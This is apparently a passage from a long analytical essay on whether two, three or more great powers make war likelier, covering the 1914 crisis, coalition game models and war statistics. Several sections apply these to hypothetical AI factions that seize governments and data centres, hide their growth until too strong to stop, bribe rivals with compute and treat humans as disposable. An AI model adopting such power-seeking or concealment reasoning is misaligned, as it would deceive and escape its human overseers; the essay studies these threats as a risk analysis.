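On 23 July Austria-Hungary sent Serbia a list of demands with a 48-hour deadline. Serbia accepted most of them but would not let Austro-Hungarian officials take part in an investigation on its soil. The British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, suggested that Britain, France, Germany and Italy mediate together. Germany refused, and on 28 July Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia.

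Russia now had to choose between abandoning Serbia and preparing to fight. It had backed down over Bosnia five years earlier, and this time it had firmer French support. On 30 July the tsar ordered the whole army to mobilise, which meant calling up reservists and moving troops to the frontiers. This put Germany under time pressure, because its plan depended on beating France before Russia was ready.

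Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August and on France on 3 August. It invaded Belgium on 4 August to get around France's border defences, and Britain declared war the same day. Austria-Hungary, whose quarrel had started the crisis, did not declare war on Russia until 6 August.

### Did the number of powers or the two blocs cause the war?

Waltz blames the presence of several powers of roughly equal strength, none of which could restrain its partners as the United States did over Suez. In Wayman's theory, the two hostile camps were also partly to blame. The failure of Grey's proposal fits this theory, since each of the four proposed mediators had ties to one of the camps.

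*Does Chain-Ganging Cause The Outbreak Of War?* (2011) argues that chain-gang theory is logically flawed and that allies did not drag one another into war in 1914. Some details support this criticism. Germany could still have urged restraint when it promised to support Austria-Hungary, since Russia had not yet acted, and it went to war with Russia five days before Austria-Hungary did. Italy, which was allied to both, stayed neutral in 1914 and joined their enemies in 1915. In the Balkan crisis of 1912, French leaders were keener on a strong military response than their Russian allies were, which suggests that France did not need to be dragged into war.

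But fear for an ally can affect a government's choices long before a crisis. Germany might have been less willing to back Austria-Hungary if it had not expected to be isolated without its ally. It seems that dependence on allies made a local war harder to contain, but that particular governments decided to risk one.

The long periods without a general war also count against any claim that having many powers quickly leads to disaster. No two European great powers fought each other between 1815 and 1854, or in Europe between 1871 and 1914. Between 1854 and 1871, Britain and France fought Russia in the Crimea, and Austria, France and Prussia fought one another in several short wars, but none of these became general. One reason was that other powers stayed out. Britain, Russia and Austria-Hungary did so when Prussia beat France in 1870–71, which kept that war limited but also let Prussia create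 the united Germany that later frightened them all.

So neither five great powers nor two blocs were enough to cause a general war. In 1912 and 1913, during the Balkan wars, the ambassadors of all six leading states met in London and agreed on borders for a new Albanian state. Christensen and Snyder suggest that peace held in the late 1880s because each of Germany's opponents looked too well defended to conquer, though they also allow for Bismarck's skill and limited aims. In the 1930s, the same belief in strong defences encouraged states to leave Germany's victims undefended. Such a belief protects a balance only if the would-be attacker shares it, and Hitler trusted in attack more than his opponents did.

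These cases provide almost no test of a system with exactly three powers. Europe had five or six great powers, and *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* points out that modern history has no example of a three-power system.

### If one AI faction pulled ahead

Applying the European cases to AI is reasoning by analogy. Suppose four AI factions, A, B, C and D, have similar strength, with or without humans directing them, and A starts to improve much faster than the others.

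B, C and D might believe that defence was easy if each had copies of itself in many places and software that it thought A could not break. They would then be tempted to pass the buck, each hoping that another would take on the burden of slowing A down, perhaps by sabotage. A would do best not to alarm all three at once. It might take over one weak government or data-centre operator at a time, and use the extra computing hardware to improve faster. Humans could be taken over this way, as Czechoslovakia was by Germany, if they held valuable hardware and no strong faction thought they were worth a fight.

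Buck-passing might appeal less to AI factions than it did to Stalin, who could expect Germany to fight its way through other countries before it reached him. Christensen and Snyder limit their theory mainly to a layout in which neighbours are enemies and an enemy's neighbour is a friend. A faction that attacked over computer networks could reach all its rivals directly, so none could shelter behind another.

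If the factions instead believed that one attack could destroy a rival within hours, they would be more likely to commit to their allies in advance. Suppose B runs on chips that only C's factories make, and C provokes a fight with A. B cannot let C lose and has no time to see how the fighting goes, so it joins immediately. A can foresee this, so it plans to attack B and C together from the start, much as Germany planned to attack France in any war with Russia.

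Christensen and Snyder suggest that the last big war shapes what leaders believe about the next. AI factions would have no earlier war to learn from. A single successful attack on a minor system might convince all of them that attack was easy, and factions that had been waiting for one another could rush into binding pacts within days. If every faction could survive any attack and all of them knew it, they would be unlikely either to wait for one another or to rush into pacts. Christensen and Snyder expect something similar among several nuclear powers, except that those with small arsenals an enemy could destroy would still need allies.

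Time would matter most for factions that humans direct. In 1914 more than five weeks passed between the murder in Sarajevo and Britain's entry into the war, and for much of that time a government could still have changed course. If an attack could be over in hours, an alliance meant to stop it might have to respond automatically. The people in charge of B could then find themselves at war because of something C's systems had done overnight.

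## Which coalitions hold: models with two, three and four powers

Kaplan expected great powers to spare a beaten rival because they might need it later as an ally. Whether sparing it is in their interest depends on how strong each power is, and game theorists have studied this in models small enough to check by hand. In several of these models, a third power protects the weaker of two others even though it would gladly destroy both.

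The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin built one of the simplest models in *Coalition Formation in Non-democracies* (2008). It describes politics without enforceable rules, such as a struggle for power inside a dictatorship. That situation resembles anarchy among great powers.

### Three powers that cannot trust one another

In this model each player has a fixed amount of power. Any group with more than half of the remaining power can always eliminate everyone outside it while losing almost nothing, and the losers' power disappears with them. The same rules then apply to the survivors, who may turn on one another. Players cannot make binding promises. Each player's first priority is to survive, and its second is to hold as large a share of the remaining power as possible.

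If a power of strength 4 faces one of strength 3, the stronger power has more than half of the total strength and eliminates the weaker one. If two powers of strength 4 face each other, each has exactly half, so neither can eliminate the other.

Now add a third power, with strength 5, to the 3 and the 4. The total is 12, so a group needs more than 6 to win. No power has that much alone, but any two together do. Once a pair had won, though, its stronger member would eliminate the weaker, as the 4 does to the 3 in the example above. The 3 therefore refuses to join either of the others, and the 4 refuses to join the 5. No pair forms, so all three survive, including the 3, which the 4 would have eliminated if there had been no third power.

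A coalition is self-enforcing if its members will not turn on one another once it has won. The group of three is self-enforcing here because no two of its members would form a self-enforcing coalition on their own.

Small changes in strength can undo this protection. If the strengths are 4, 4 and 5, the two weaker powers have 8 of the total 13 and can safely eliminate the strongest, because neither could then eliminate the other. If the strengths are 4, 5 and 5, the two stronger powers eliminate the weakest for the same reason. If all three have a strength of 4, any two can eliminate the third. If the strengths are 3, 4 and 8, the strongest power outweighs the other two combined and eliminates both. Apart from some exact ties, three powers are safe in this model only if no two are equally strong and none is as strong as the other two combined.

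In the cases with two equal powers, their coalition holds because neither partner could eliminate the other after their victory. Exact equality is rare in practice, but two AI factions of unequal size might be in the same position if each had hidden copies that the other could not find. They could then safely combine against a third faction that had no such protection.

### Adding a fourth power

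Suppose we add a fourth power, with strength 10, to the 3, the 4 and the 5. The total is now 22, so a coalition needs more than 11 to win. The 10 could win with any one partner, but it would then eliminate that partner, so nobody joins it. The 3, the 4 and the 5 together have 12. After removing the 10, they would be back in the three-power case, where all of them survive, so each can join safely. Each also gains a larger share of the total. The 3's share, for example, rises from about 14% to 25%.

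The power with a strength of 10 is eliminated because it is the strongest but weaker than the other three combined. In a system with powers of strength 3, 4 and 5, the same happens to any fourth power with a strength above 5 and below 12. Above 12, the fourth power eliminates all the others. At exactly 12, nobody can win and all four survive. The fourth power would be safer with a strength of 2 than with 10, because it would then unite with the powers of strength 3 and 4 to eliminate the strongest.

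An AI faction that improved quickly might pass from 11 to 13 before its rivals measured it again. The rivals would have a reason to attack while it was still below 12. This is the preventive motive that Copeland describes, except that here several threatened powers can act on it together. The faction, in turn, would have a reason to hide its progress until it had passed 12.

A fourth power doesn't always lead to an attack. Suppose the strengths are 2, 3, 6 and 10. The three weaker powers together have 11 of 21, just enough to remove the 10. But the 6 would then eliminate the 2 and the 3, so those two refuse to help. If the 10 joined a winning group, it would go on to eliminate its partners. No group can safely form, so all four survive.

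| Strengths | What happens | Who survives |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4 | The 4 eliminates the 3 | 4 |
| 4, 4 | Neither has more than half | Both |
| 3, 4, 5 | The weaker member of every pair refuses | All three |
| 4, 4, 5 | The two 4s eliminate the 5 | 4, 4 |
| 3, 4, 8 | The 8 eliminates the others | 8 |
| 3, 4, 5, 10 | The 3, the 4 and the 5 eliminate the 10 | 3, 4, 5 |
| 2, 3, 6, 10 | Every winning group contains a member that would turn on the rest | All four |

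Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin also found that when the powers are nearly but never exactly equal, only groups of one, three, seven, fifteen and so on can last. Two powers shrink to one, and three all survive. Among four, three can safely unite against the other. If the strengths are 10, 11, 12 and 13, the three weaker powers remove the 13. Five or six powers also shrink to three. Seven hold together because any winning group among them would have four, five or six members and would itself shrink to three, so the members who expected to be dropped would refuse to join.

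In this model, adding a third power to two nearly equal ones lets all of them survive, but adding a fourth leads to one being eliminated. More powers therefore don't consistently make the system safer or less safe. The outcome depends at least as much on how power is distributed as on how many powers there are.

### What a binding promise would change

In the earlier example of the 3, the 4 and the 5, if the 4 can bind itself never to attack the 3, the two together have 7 of 12 and can eliminate the 5. The 3's share of the surviving power then rises from 25% to 43%, and the 4's rises from 33% to 57%. Joining the 5 instead would give the 3 only 38% and the 4 only 44%, so the two weaker powers ally and eliminate the 5, which had been safe only because they could not trust each other.

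The political scientist William Riker argued in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962) that players dividing a fixed prize form coalitions just large enough to win. The pact between the 3 and the 4 fits this description. Wagner points out in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power* (1986) that Riker's argument fails for states because it assumes someone can enforce coalition agreements. He concludes that giving states more ability to make binding agreements may make an international system less stable. Much of the writing on international cooperation at the time suggested the opposite.

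Mistrust can also be fatal. Suppose everyone can see that the power with strength 5 will grow to 8 next year, while the powers with strengths 3 and 4 will stay as they are. The strongest will then eliminate both of the others. The two weaker powers could stop it by acting together now, but the weakest expects its partner to eliminate it straight afterwards, so it gains nothing lasting by helping. A binding promise between the two would let both survive, but without one they may do nothing until it is too late.

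All three would also survive if they made a binding promise never to attack anyone. But the 3 and the 4 do better with a pact against the 5, so they would make the three-way promise only if they were unable or unwilling to agree on that pact. AI factions might be able to bind themselves more easily than states can, though this is uncertain. If so, a standoff among three of them could end in a deal between two.

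### When the winners take what the loser had

In the model above, the loser's power disappears, but conquerors usually want to keep what they conquer. Wagner studies a system in which attackers absorb their victim's resources. States choose in turn, knowing what the others have already done, and no one enforces their agreements.

Suppose three states have 4 units of resources each and two of them attack the third. The victim can concentrate its forces against one attacker, leaving the other unopposed. The unopposed attacker keeps taking the victim's resources. With more than 6 of the 12 units, it could defeat both of the others, so the other attacker has to change sides before that happens. The unopposed attacker stops at 6, and the victim survives with whatever remains. How much that is depends on how fast an attacker can absorb resources and how long the other attacker takes to redirect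 its forces.

The victim survives because neither attacker can stop its ally from taking too much. Wagner suggests that the quarrel between the United States and the Soviet Union over the division of Germany after 1945 may be an example. The two had defeated Germany together, but neither would let the other have all of it.

This reasoning helps explain Wagner's surprising result that conflict of interest makes a system more stable. If one state's gain is always another's loss, each state has to worry when its partner gains. Wagner finds that every member can survive in a system of two, three, four or five states, and that three is, in a well-defined sense, the most stable number.

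Stability here means only that the members survive. Wagner shows that each kind of system has at least one distribution of power that brings peace as well as survival. The more stable of these peaceful distributions are unequal. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* attributes to him a broader claim than he makes, that three-power systems are inherently peaceful.

Inequality can bring peace, as when three powers have strengths of 6, 4 and 2. The strongest has exactly half the total, so it cannot defeat the other two together and they cannot defeat it. Neither of the weaker powers would help the strongest destroy the other, because the strongest would then have more than half.

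A threatened state might also bring about such a split by giving up some of its resources. Suppose three states have 4 units each, and two prepare to attack the third. The victim can give 2 units to one attacker, which then has 6. That is the largest share the attacker can hold safely, and since it got there without fighting, it no longer needs its ally. The victim keeps 2 units and its independence. Wagner credits the idea to Emerson Niou and Robert Powell, who each suggested it to him. He adds that it works only if the other attacker cannot respond before the transfer is complete. Otherwise that attacker can offer to help the victim instead, and the two can unite against the state trying to take advantage of the gift.

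One AI faction might bribe another with access to computing hardware. Access can change hands in minutes, much faster than a province, so the bribe could be complete before the third faction noticed it.

The same idea is central to *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems* (1986), by Niou and Peter Ordeshook. They assume that leaders want as many resources as they can get, but temper this with the aim of keeping their country alive. In their theory, a state is safe if it is "essential", meaning that it can turn at least one losing coalition into a winning one by joining it. Every member of the 3-4-5 system is essential, because any two of them together hold a majority.

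For the powers 3, 4, 5 and 10, the theory gives a different answer from Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's, in which the 10 is eliminated. In Niou and Ordeshook's theory, the 10 is essential and can save itself by giving away power, for example 6 units to the 5. The 5 would then have 11 of the 22 units, exactly half, and nobody could eliminate anyone. The 10 would fall to 4 but survive.

A state that is not essential has nothing to bargain with, because no losing coalition can win by recruiting it. If a state with strength 1 is added to three powers with strengths 3, 4 and 5, the total is 13, and any two of the larger powers already have more than half without it. They can divide the small state among themselves without losing a useful ally. Humans might be in the same position among much stronger AI factions.

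Ordeshook, Niou and Rose distinguish two kinds of stability. A system has system stability when no state risks losing its sovereignty, and resource stability when the distribution of wealth and power can change only through uneven economic growth. In Niou and Ordeshook's theory, three equal states have system stability because a threatened state can always stop an attack by giving resources to an attacker. They lack resource stability because that transfer changes the distribution. The split of 6, 4 and 2 has both.

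Growth can upset a balance that depends on one state having exactly half the resources. If the state with 6 grows to 7 and the others don't grow, it has more than half and can eliminate them. Ordeshook and Niou's later work with Rose adds growth, preventive war, losses from fighting and geography to the theory. Growth would matter more in a standoff among fast-improving AI factions than it did among European states, since a faction could pass half the total in weeks.

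Collective security might also protect a state that no one needs. Its members all agree to unite against any aggressor, whoever the victim is. Niou and Ordeshook's *Stability in Anarchic International Systems* compares it with the balance of power, again without any outside body to enforce agreements. The state of size 1 in the example above could not rely on a balance of power, so it would need the larger states to follow a rule of collective security. Each larger state would have to expect the others to punish it for ignoring that rule.

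### Why three might be the worst number

The American political scientist Randall Schweller reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Wagner about three powers. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* argues that a three-power system has the tension of a two-power system without its stability. Each power watches the others constantly and reacts to every crisis, as two powers do, but if two combine, the third cannot balance them alone and has no fourth power to turn to. In a larger system, a state may also hesitate to attack because it is unsure who will oppose it. Three powers know exactly who their rivals are, so this uncertainty restrains them less.

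Schweller is most worried about three equal powers, where any cooperation between two threatens the third's existence. Waltz likewise expected two of three powers to gang up on the third and share the spoils, leaving a two-power system. If three powers have 6 units each, two can take 3 each from the third and end up with 9 each. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model gives the same result for three equal powers. Wagner would answer that the partners can't count on an even split. Whichever got a little more than 9 could destroy the other, so each has reason to hold back or change sides.

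The argument about unequal powers is less gloomy than it first appears. Schweller's example has a 9, a 6 and a 3, and assumes that victors divide the spoils roughly in proportion to their strength:

| Who unites | Victim | Strengths afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 9 and 6 | 3 | 11 and 7 |
| 9 and 3 | 6 | 13 and 5 |
| 6 and 3 | 9 | 12 and 6 |

Among three powers with strengths 9, 6 and 3, the 3 ends up with more if it joins the 6 than if it joins the 9, so the two weaker powers should side with each other. But either partner is at least twice as strong as the 3, and if strength decides wars and promises do not bind, it will eliminate the 3 once the other rival is gone. The 3's best course is to help the 6 hold off the 9 without destroying the 9.

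The powers with 6 and 3 units have 9 together, so they can only match the power with 9. As in the split of 6, 4 and 2, one power has exactly half of the total and nobody can win. By Wagner's reasoning, Schweller's example of a dangerous system would therefore be peaceful, provided that the two weaker powers stand together and the strongest one stops growing.

Part of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what states want. Schweller allows some states to be satisfied and others to be determined to overturn the existing order, while the game models give all states the same goals. A power that cared more about destroying an enemy than about surviving afterwards would ignore the calculation that protects the 3, the 4 and the 5, and a misaligned AI faction might have goals of that kind.

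### When the stronger side can lose

The worked cases so far assume that the stronger side always wins, and the results change a great deal without that assumption. Suppose instead that a side's chance of winning equals its share of the strength in the fight, and the winner takes everything. A power of strength 4 that attacks one of strength 3 then has a 57% chance of getting the combined total. But it already holds 57% of that total, so on average it gains nothing, and any damage from the fighting leaves it worse off on average.

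Attacking together brings no gain on average either. If the powers of size 3 and 4 attack the power of size 5, they win with probability 7/12. The power of size 3 would then have 3/7 of everything, so its expected share is 7/12 × 3/7 = 1/4, the same share it started with. Nobody needs a protector here, because nobody gains on average by attacking.

Real conflicts probably fall between these extremes. If each side's chance of winning is proportional to the cube of its strength, a side with strength 4 beats one with strength 3 about 70% of the time, and an attack may be worthwhile. The coalition models fit best where a small lead makes victory almost certain. It is unclear whether this would be true of fights between AI factions.

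Their models also require the powers to know one another's strength. The 3 refuses to join the 4 because it knows it is the weaker of the two. If each believed it was slightly stronger than the other, both would agree to remove the 5, each expecting to eliminate the other afterwards. AI factions whose strength lay mostly in secret software could easily misjudge each other in this way.

In a truel, or three-way duel, the odds can favour the weakest player. In a well-known version, three people take turns to shoot, in an order drawn by lot, until only one is alive. One always hits, another hits 80% of the time, and the third hits half the time. Everyone knows these figures, nobody can make an alliance, and a shooter may deliberately miss.

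The two better shooters aim at each other, since each is the other's greatest danger. The worst shooter does best to miss on purpose while both of them are alive. If it killed the middle shooter, the best would kill it on the next turn. If it killed the best shooter, the middle one would fire at it next with an 80% chance of success. If it waits, one of them kills the other, and it gets the first shot at the survivor.

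| Shooter's accuracy | Chance of being the last one alive |
|---|---|
| 100% | 30% |
| 80% | 18% |
| 50% | 52% |

The weakest shooter is the most likely to survive because the others fight and choose more dangerous targets. This differs from the case of the 3 beside the 4 and the 5, where the 3 survives because nobody dares to form a coalition.

The worst shot has this advantage only if it is accurate enough to threaten the winner of the fight between the other two. If it hits only 10% of the time, its chance of being the last one alive falls to about 11%, while the best shot's rises to 54%. The worst shot still gets to shoot first at the survivor, but it nearly always misses. Likewise, a weak AI faction could gain by staying out of a fight between two stronger ones only if it could seriously damage the survivor.

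## What the record of great-power wars shows

In coalition models, three powers can be safer or more dangerous than two, depending on how the modeller divides strength among them. History offers a check on these results. Political scientists have spent decades looking for patterns in the great powers' armies, alliances and wars, and most of their tests use the Correlates of War database, which begins in 1816. It contains few wars between major powers. *The Long Peace* (Siverson and Ward 2002) lists ten since 1816, which researchers have to divide among two-power and many-power periods, loose and tight alliances, and two very different centuries.

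### Concentrated power and tight blocs, 1815–1965

Wayman wrote down his two expectations, about the size of wars and the amount of war, and showed them to colleagues before he analysed any data. He then measured the major-power system every five years from 1815 to 1965, moving three measurements to 1913, 1938 and 1946 because of the world wars, and compared each with the wars of the next five years. He measured war size in nation-months, so three countries fighting for ten months count as thirty.

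He counts the system as a two-power one if the two strongest major powers hold more than half of the major powers' combined capabilities.

| | Two strongest hold more than half | Power more evenly spread |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the years | 66% | 34% |
| Share of major-power wars that began then | 73% | 27% |
| Share of those wars that were large | About a quarter | Three quarters |

Wars began about 40% more often per year in the two-power years than in the other years, a difference that Wayman treats as chance. But wars in the two-power years usually stayed small, while most that began in the other years, including both world wars, grew large.

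The link weakens when he moves the cut-offs. A more serious problem is that the Cold War supplies only about 20 of the 150 years, so most of his two-power years, roughly 80, come from before 1945, when there were several great powers and few historians would call any two of them superpowers. He found that wars stayed smaller when the top two powers held a larger share of the power, which doesn't by itself show that a system like the Cold War limits wars.

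Wayman measures alliances by counting each bloc of powers with mutual defence pacts as one pole and each major power outside a bloc as another, then dividing the total by the number of major powers. Six powers in two blocs of three would score 0.33, and six powers without allies would score 1. The main low points came just before the First World War and during the Cold War. The score's correlation with the share of power held by the top two powers is only 0.01, which supports his view that polarity in alliances and polarity in power are separate.

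In the twentieth century, war tended to decline when alliances loosened from one measurement to the next. The correlation between the two changes is −0.56 on a scale from −1 to 1, which means that about 31% (the square of −0.56) of the variation in one goes with variation in the other. In the nineteenth century, loosening alliances instead tended to come before larger wars, with a correlation of 0.31, compared with −0.48 for the same measure in the twentieth century.

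Wayman suggests that nineteenth-century governments that expected trouble left their blocs to keep their options open, so loose alliances were a symptom of approaching war. He had no measure of hostility to test this. The twentieth-century evidence that supports him is open to the same doubt. Governments that expect war may also tighten their alliances, as France and Russia did before 1914, in which case the blocs would be a sign of coming war and not necessarily a cause of it.

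### Different counts, different answers

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita got nearly the opposite result for the twentieth century. In *Measuring Systemic Polarity* (1975), as Wayman reports it, he counted blocs among all states, not just the major powers, and calculated how many pairs of blocs could come into conflict. The number of pairs correlated with the amount of war over the next five years (0.32), and increases in that number correlated more strongly (0.52).

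The disagreement comes largely from how blocs are counted. In 1960, Bueno de Mesquita's scheme had eleven clusters, one of which was just Finland and Mongolia. That cluster raised the number of possible quarrels between clusters from 45 to 55, as much as NATO did. His measure puts the 1950s among the four most multipolar decades, while Wayman's ranks that decade as the most tightly two-bloc since Napoleon. When Wayman compared eight published indices of alliance polarity, some moved in opposite directions.

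Bueno de Mesquita (1978), in *Systemic Polarization and the Occurrence and Duration of War*, later argued that uncertainty comes from changes in the structure of the system, not from the structure itself. His tests did not support the usual claims about polarity, but he found that the tightening of blocs was associated with war in the twentieth century, and Wayman agrees. Charles Ostrom and John Aldrich, who counted only major powers outside any bloc and blocs that included a major power, found support for the view that the number of independent actors may not matter very much.

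In *War-prone systems*, Geller and Singer (1998) argue that much of the confusion arises because "polarity" can refer to either states or blocs. *A comparative test of theories of polarity and conflict* (2009) identifies a similar problem and addresses it by testing several scholars' classifications, including Mearsheimer's, with the same research design.

Researchers also disagree about whether wars last longer with two poles or with more. In *International Subsystems*, Michael Haas (1970) looked beyond the European great powers to 21 regional systems in Europe, Asia and Hawaii between 1649 and 1963. He concluded, in a line Wayman quotes, that "bipolarity brings fewer but longer wars". Nilsson (2021), in *The Magnitude of Warfare Revisited*, found what he calls initial support for the opposite view, that wars last longer when there are more poles. He studied the years 1816 to 1992 using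 five measures of polarity and a hazard model, which estimates how likely an ongoing war is to end at each point.

Haas's result needs caution because he had far more variables than cases, with 68 measures for 21 systems in one analysis. Wayman also complains that Haas sorted the systems by impression and did not make clear whether he meant the distribution of power or the pattern of alliances. In Haas's data, systems with more poles also tended to have more war and more member states that could fight, so it is hard to say whether the number of poles or the number of states mattered.

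Longer records contain more wars. Between 1494 and 1983, war among the leading global powers was least likely when one power dominated or nearly did, slightly more likely with two, and much more likely with several. In some periods, though, war was as likely with two powers as with several. Levy, in *War in the Modern Great Power System*, found that over five centuries wars between great powers became rarer and, in every respect except duration, more serious. Anyone who compares a recent two-power period with older many-power ones may therefore mistake this trend for an effect of the number of powers.

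### How unusual was the Cold War peace?

The belief that two powers are safer than many owes much to the decades after 1945. Levy (2002), in *War and Peace*, estimates that great-power wars occurred about once a decade on average over five centuries, with arguably none since 1945. He had earlier calculated from the same long record that the chance of 44 years without such a war among the leading states was about 0.005.

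If wars start at random at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of none in *t* years is e^(−*rt*). At one war a decade, the chance of a 44-year gap is about 1.2%. Levy's figure corresponds to a slightly higher rate, about one war every eight years. But the ten wars since 1816 average about one every two decades, and at that rate the chance of the same gap is about 11%. The Cold War peace was therefore very unlikely by the standards of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, but only somewhat unlikely by those of the nineteenth.

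Siverson and Ward count years of peace instead of wars. They take every pair of major powers since 1816 and measure how often a pair stayed at peace for 42 years in a row, the length of the period from 1947 to the fall of the Berlin Wall in 1989. Together the pairs had 2,660 years of peace, which contain 881 overlapping stretches of 42 years, so they put the probability of such a stretch at about one third. Not all of these pairs were friendly. Britain and France stayed at peace from 1816 to 1940 despite two arms races and a French invasion scare that led Britain to build coastal fortresses.

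The one-third figure is generous because the stretches overlap so heavily. Britain and the United States alone contribute 62 of them, all from a single peace of 103 years. The figure also describes one pair at a time, whereas the usual claim about the Cold War is that all the great powers were at peace together. Siverson and Ward make a better argument, based on the number of pairs of major powers that could have fought. That number averaged 19.9 from 1871 to 1913 and 11.8 from 1947 to 2000. The earlier peace had more chances to fail, though it, too, is unbroken only if one leaves out the Russo-Japanese War.

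They also add up the months that pairs of major powers spent at war. Between 1816 and 1913, there were 78 such months in 1,476 pair-years (one pair for one year), so pairs were at war about 0.4% of the time. Between 1947 and 1989, there were 99 months in 628 pair-years, or about 1.3% of the time, three times the earlier rate. But all 99 months come from the Korean War, in which China fought the United States, Britain and France. The Correlates of War project counts China as a major power from 1950. If China was not yet a major power, as some scholars suspect, the Cold War figure drops to zero.

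The United States and the Soviet Union did not fight each other directly during the Cold War, but by Siverson and Ward's count, they and their predecessors had not fought each other at any time since 1789. The world had several great powers for most of that period. Bipolarity may have helped keep the peace between the two countries, but that peace began long before the world became bipolar.

### Which older systems had two powers?

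Hopf (1991), in *Polarity, the Offense-Defense Balance, and War*, objects that Waltz relies on too few cases, namely the many-power systems before the two world wars and the single two-power system after them. He examines another change in the number of powers, in Europe between 1495 and 1559. He counts several great powers before 1521 and two afterward, the Ottoman Empire and the Habsburg dynasty, whose head, Charles V, ruled Spain, the Low Countries and much else.

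If two powers are safer than many, war should have become rarer after 1521. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) reports that Hopf found war about equally frequent before and after 1521. Hopf thinks the balance between attack and defence explains this better than the number of powers does. He includes in that balance the weapons of the time, how easily a conqueror could use captured resources to conquer more, and what leaders believed about war.

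In *Polarity and International Stability*, an exchange with Hopf, Manus Midlarsky proposed that the effect of polarity depends on the scarcity of what the powers want. This would explain both Hopf's result and the conflicts of the early seventeenth and early twentieth centuries, when there were many powers. If he is right, the number of AI factions might matter little while computing hardware is plentiful but a good deal once it runs short.

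Hopf's case depends on not counting France as a great power. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, a collection of rivalries between rising and ruling powers, includes the Habsburgs and France for the same decades and records wars between them from 1519 to 1559. France also allied with the Ottomans against the Habsburgs in the 1530s. If France was a great power, Europe had three after 1521, and Hopf's second period does not test bipolarity.

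Athens and Sparta raise the same difficulty. Many writers treat them as the classic two-power rivalry, which means the record of bipolarity includes a war of nearly three decades that cost Athens its empire. Wayman classifies that war as multipolar because both cities, in Wayman's view, depended too heavily on their allies. That classification makes bipolarity look much safer.

*Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, by Dylan Motin, finds similar disputes wherever there might have been three powers. Randall Schweller counts Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States as the three poles after 1936, but Motin thinks France was also a pole until its defeat. Some writers count China as a third pole in the later Cold War. Motin does not, because China lacked a nuclear force that could survive a first attack. Haas found a three-power system in eighteenth-century Hawaii, where Motin finds four powers.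 Scholars also disagree about whether there are one, two or three great powers today.

Motin studies three ancient cases: the Hellenistic kingdoms of the third century BC, China's Three Kingdoms in the third century AD, and China in the sixth century. He counts only central wars, meaning intense wars that involve most of the great powers and may threaten their survival, because the sources are too patchy to count smaller ones. He concludes that three-power systems are more violent than systems of two or many powers, that the two weaker powers usually unite against the strongest, and that when one power collapses, the others race to seize what it had.

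He chose the three cases because each had three powers and they differed in almost everything else. This is a sensible way to find what three-power systems have in common, but it gives weaker support for the claim that they are more violent than other systems, since he included no other kind of system for comparison.

Motin deliberately leaves aside how long the three-power balances lasted. By the usual dates, the Three Kingdoms stood for a little over forty years before the strongest, Wei, conquered Shu in 263. The sixth-century trio lasted about as long, from 534 to 577. The Hellenistic kingdoms kept their balance for roughly a century until Rome, an outsider, broke it. The Cold War, a balance between two powers, lasted about 45 years. These figures don't favour two powers or three, and four cases could hardly settle the question.

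A footnote in *Unrest Assured* quotes Waltz admitting that he confused peace with stability in his 1964 article on the bipolar world.

### Nuclear weapons as the rival explanation

Nuclear weapons arrived at almost the same time as the Cold War. Waltz credits them with much of its peace and thinks that one or another of its crises might well have led to war in earlier times. He also mentions the memory of the Second World War and the growing destructiveness of conventional weapons. Bipolarity and these other factors all date from the same few years, so the Cold War cannot show how much each contributed to peace, even if everyone agreed that it was both bipolar and unusually peaceful.

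One way to separate them is to look for cases with one and without the other.

| | Before nuclear weapons | With nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| **Two strong powers** | Europe 1521–59, on Hopf's count: war about as frequent as before | Cold War: the superpowers never fought each other |
| **Three or more strong powers** | Long peaces after 1815 and 1871, then two world wars | No agreed case |

The top row of the table supports nuclear weapons as the explanation for peace, but that comparison depends on Hopf's disputed classification. The Korean War also supports this explanation, because China had no nuclear weapons when it fought the United States. The empty cell is a serious gap for studying AI, since a standoff among several factions that could all retaliate would belong in it.

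Peace among the strongest states also outlasted bipolarity. Mueller (2021), in *War is on the Rocks*, observes that developed countries had avoided major conflicts with one another for 75 years, the last thirty of them after the Soviet Union collapsed. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but the war did not lead great powers to fight each other directly. So bipolarity was not necessary for the peace to continue. Nuclear weapons may have been, but Mueller has long argued that people have simply come to think of war as stupid, which would explain the peace without bipolarity or nuclear weapons.

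### What might hold for AI factions

Applying these results to AI means inferring from states, and some results transfer much worse than others. The war rates are the least useful, because one war a decade is an average over monarchies and republics whose relative strength changed slowly. There is no reason to expect a similar rate among systems that might double in strength within months. If peace since 1945 depends on people's disgust at war, that disgust would not restrain misaligned AI factions unless they happened to share it, though it might still restrain the humans who direct a faction.

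Wayman's finding about the size of wars is more likely to apply to AI factions, because his explanation for it doesn't depend on the actors being states. Two AI factions with their own chips, electricity and factories could abandon a reckless ally as easily as two superpowers could. But his figures come mostly from years without two superpowers, so they are only weak evidence for that explanation.

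Tightening blocs might be a useful warning of war even if they do not cause it. Humans who saw several AI factions sorting themselves into two exclusive pacts would have reason for alarm. But Wayman measured blocs at five-year intervals, and the warning may be harder to use with AI factions, which might form and break pacts from one day to the next.

The nuclear explanation for the Cold War peace applies to AI factions only if they could deter each other as nuclear states do. Each would need to be able to strike back after an attack, and its rival would need to have something it could not bear to lose. A faction with copies in hundreds of places may have nothing comparable to a capital city. Without such deterrence, the Cold War would be a poor guide to a standoff between two factions, and earlier wars between pairs of powers would be a better one.

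The statistics don't measure whether weaker parties survive. Wayman, like Siverson and Ward, counts wars between recognised states, and the Correlates of War project keeps wars of colonial conquest in a separate category. The years from 1871 to 1914 therefore appear in these studies as one of the great periods of peace, although European powers took over nearly all of Africa in that time.

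## Lead time, attack and defence between AI rivals

The record of wars between states is little help in judging how quickly one AI faction could destroy another. In a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether the first very capable AI system to act on its own would eliminate the others before they could protect themselves. The systems in their model seek power and pursue their own goals, whether or not those goals suit humans. They count any outcome with two or more survivors as multipolar, so they do not compare two powers with three, but one can change the number of rivals in their model to see the effect.

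### The race between attack and defence

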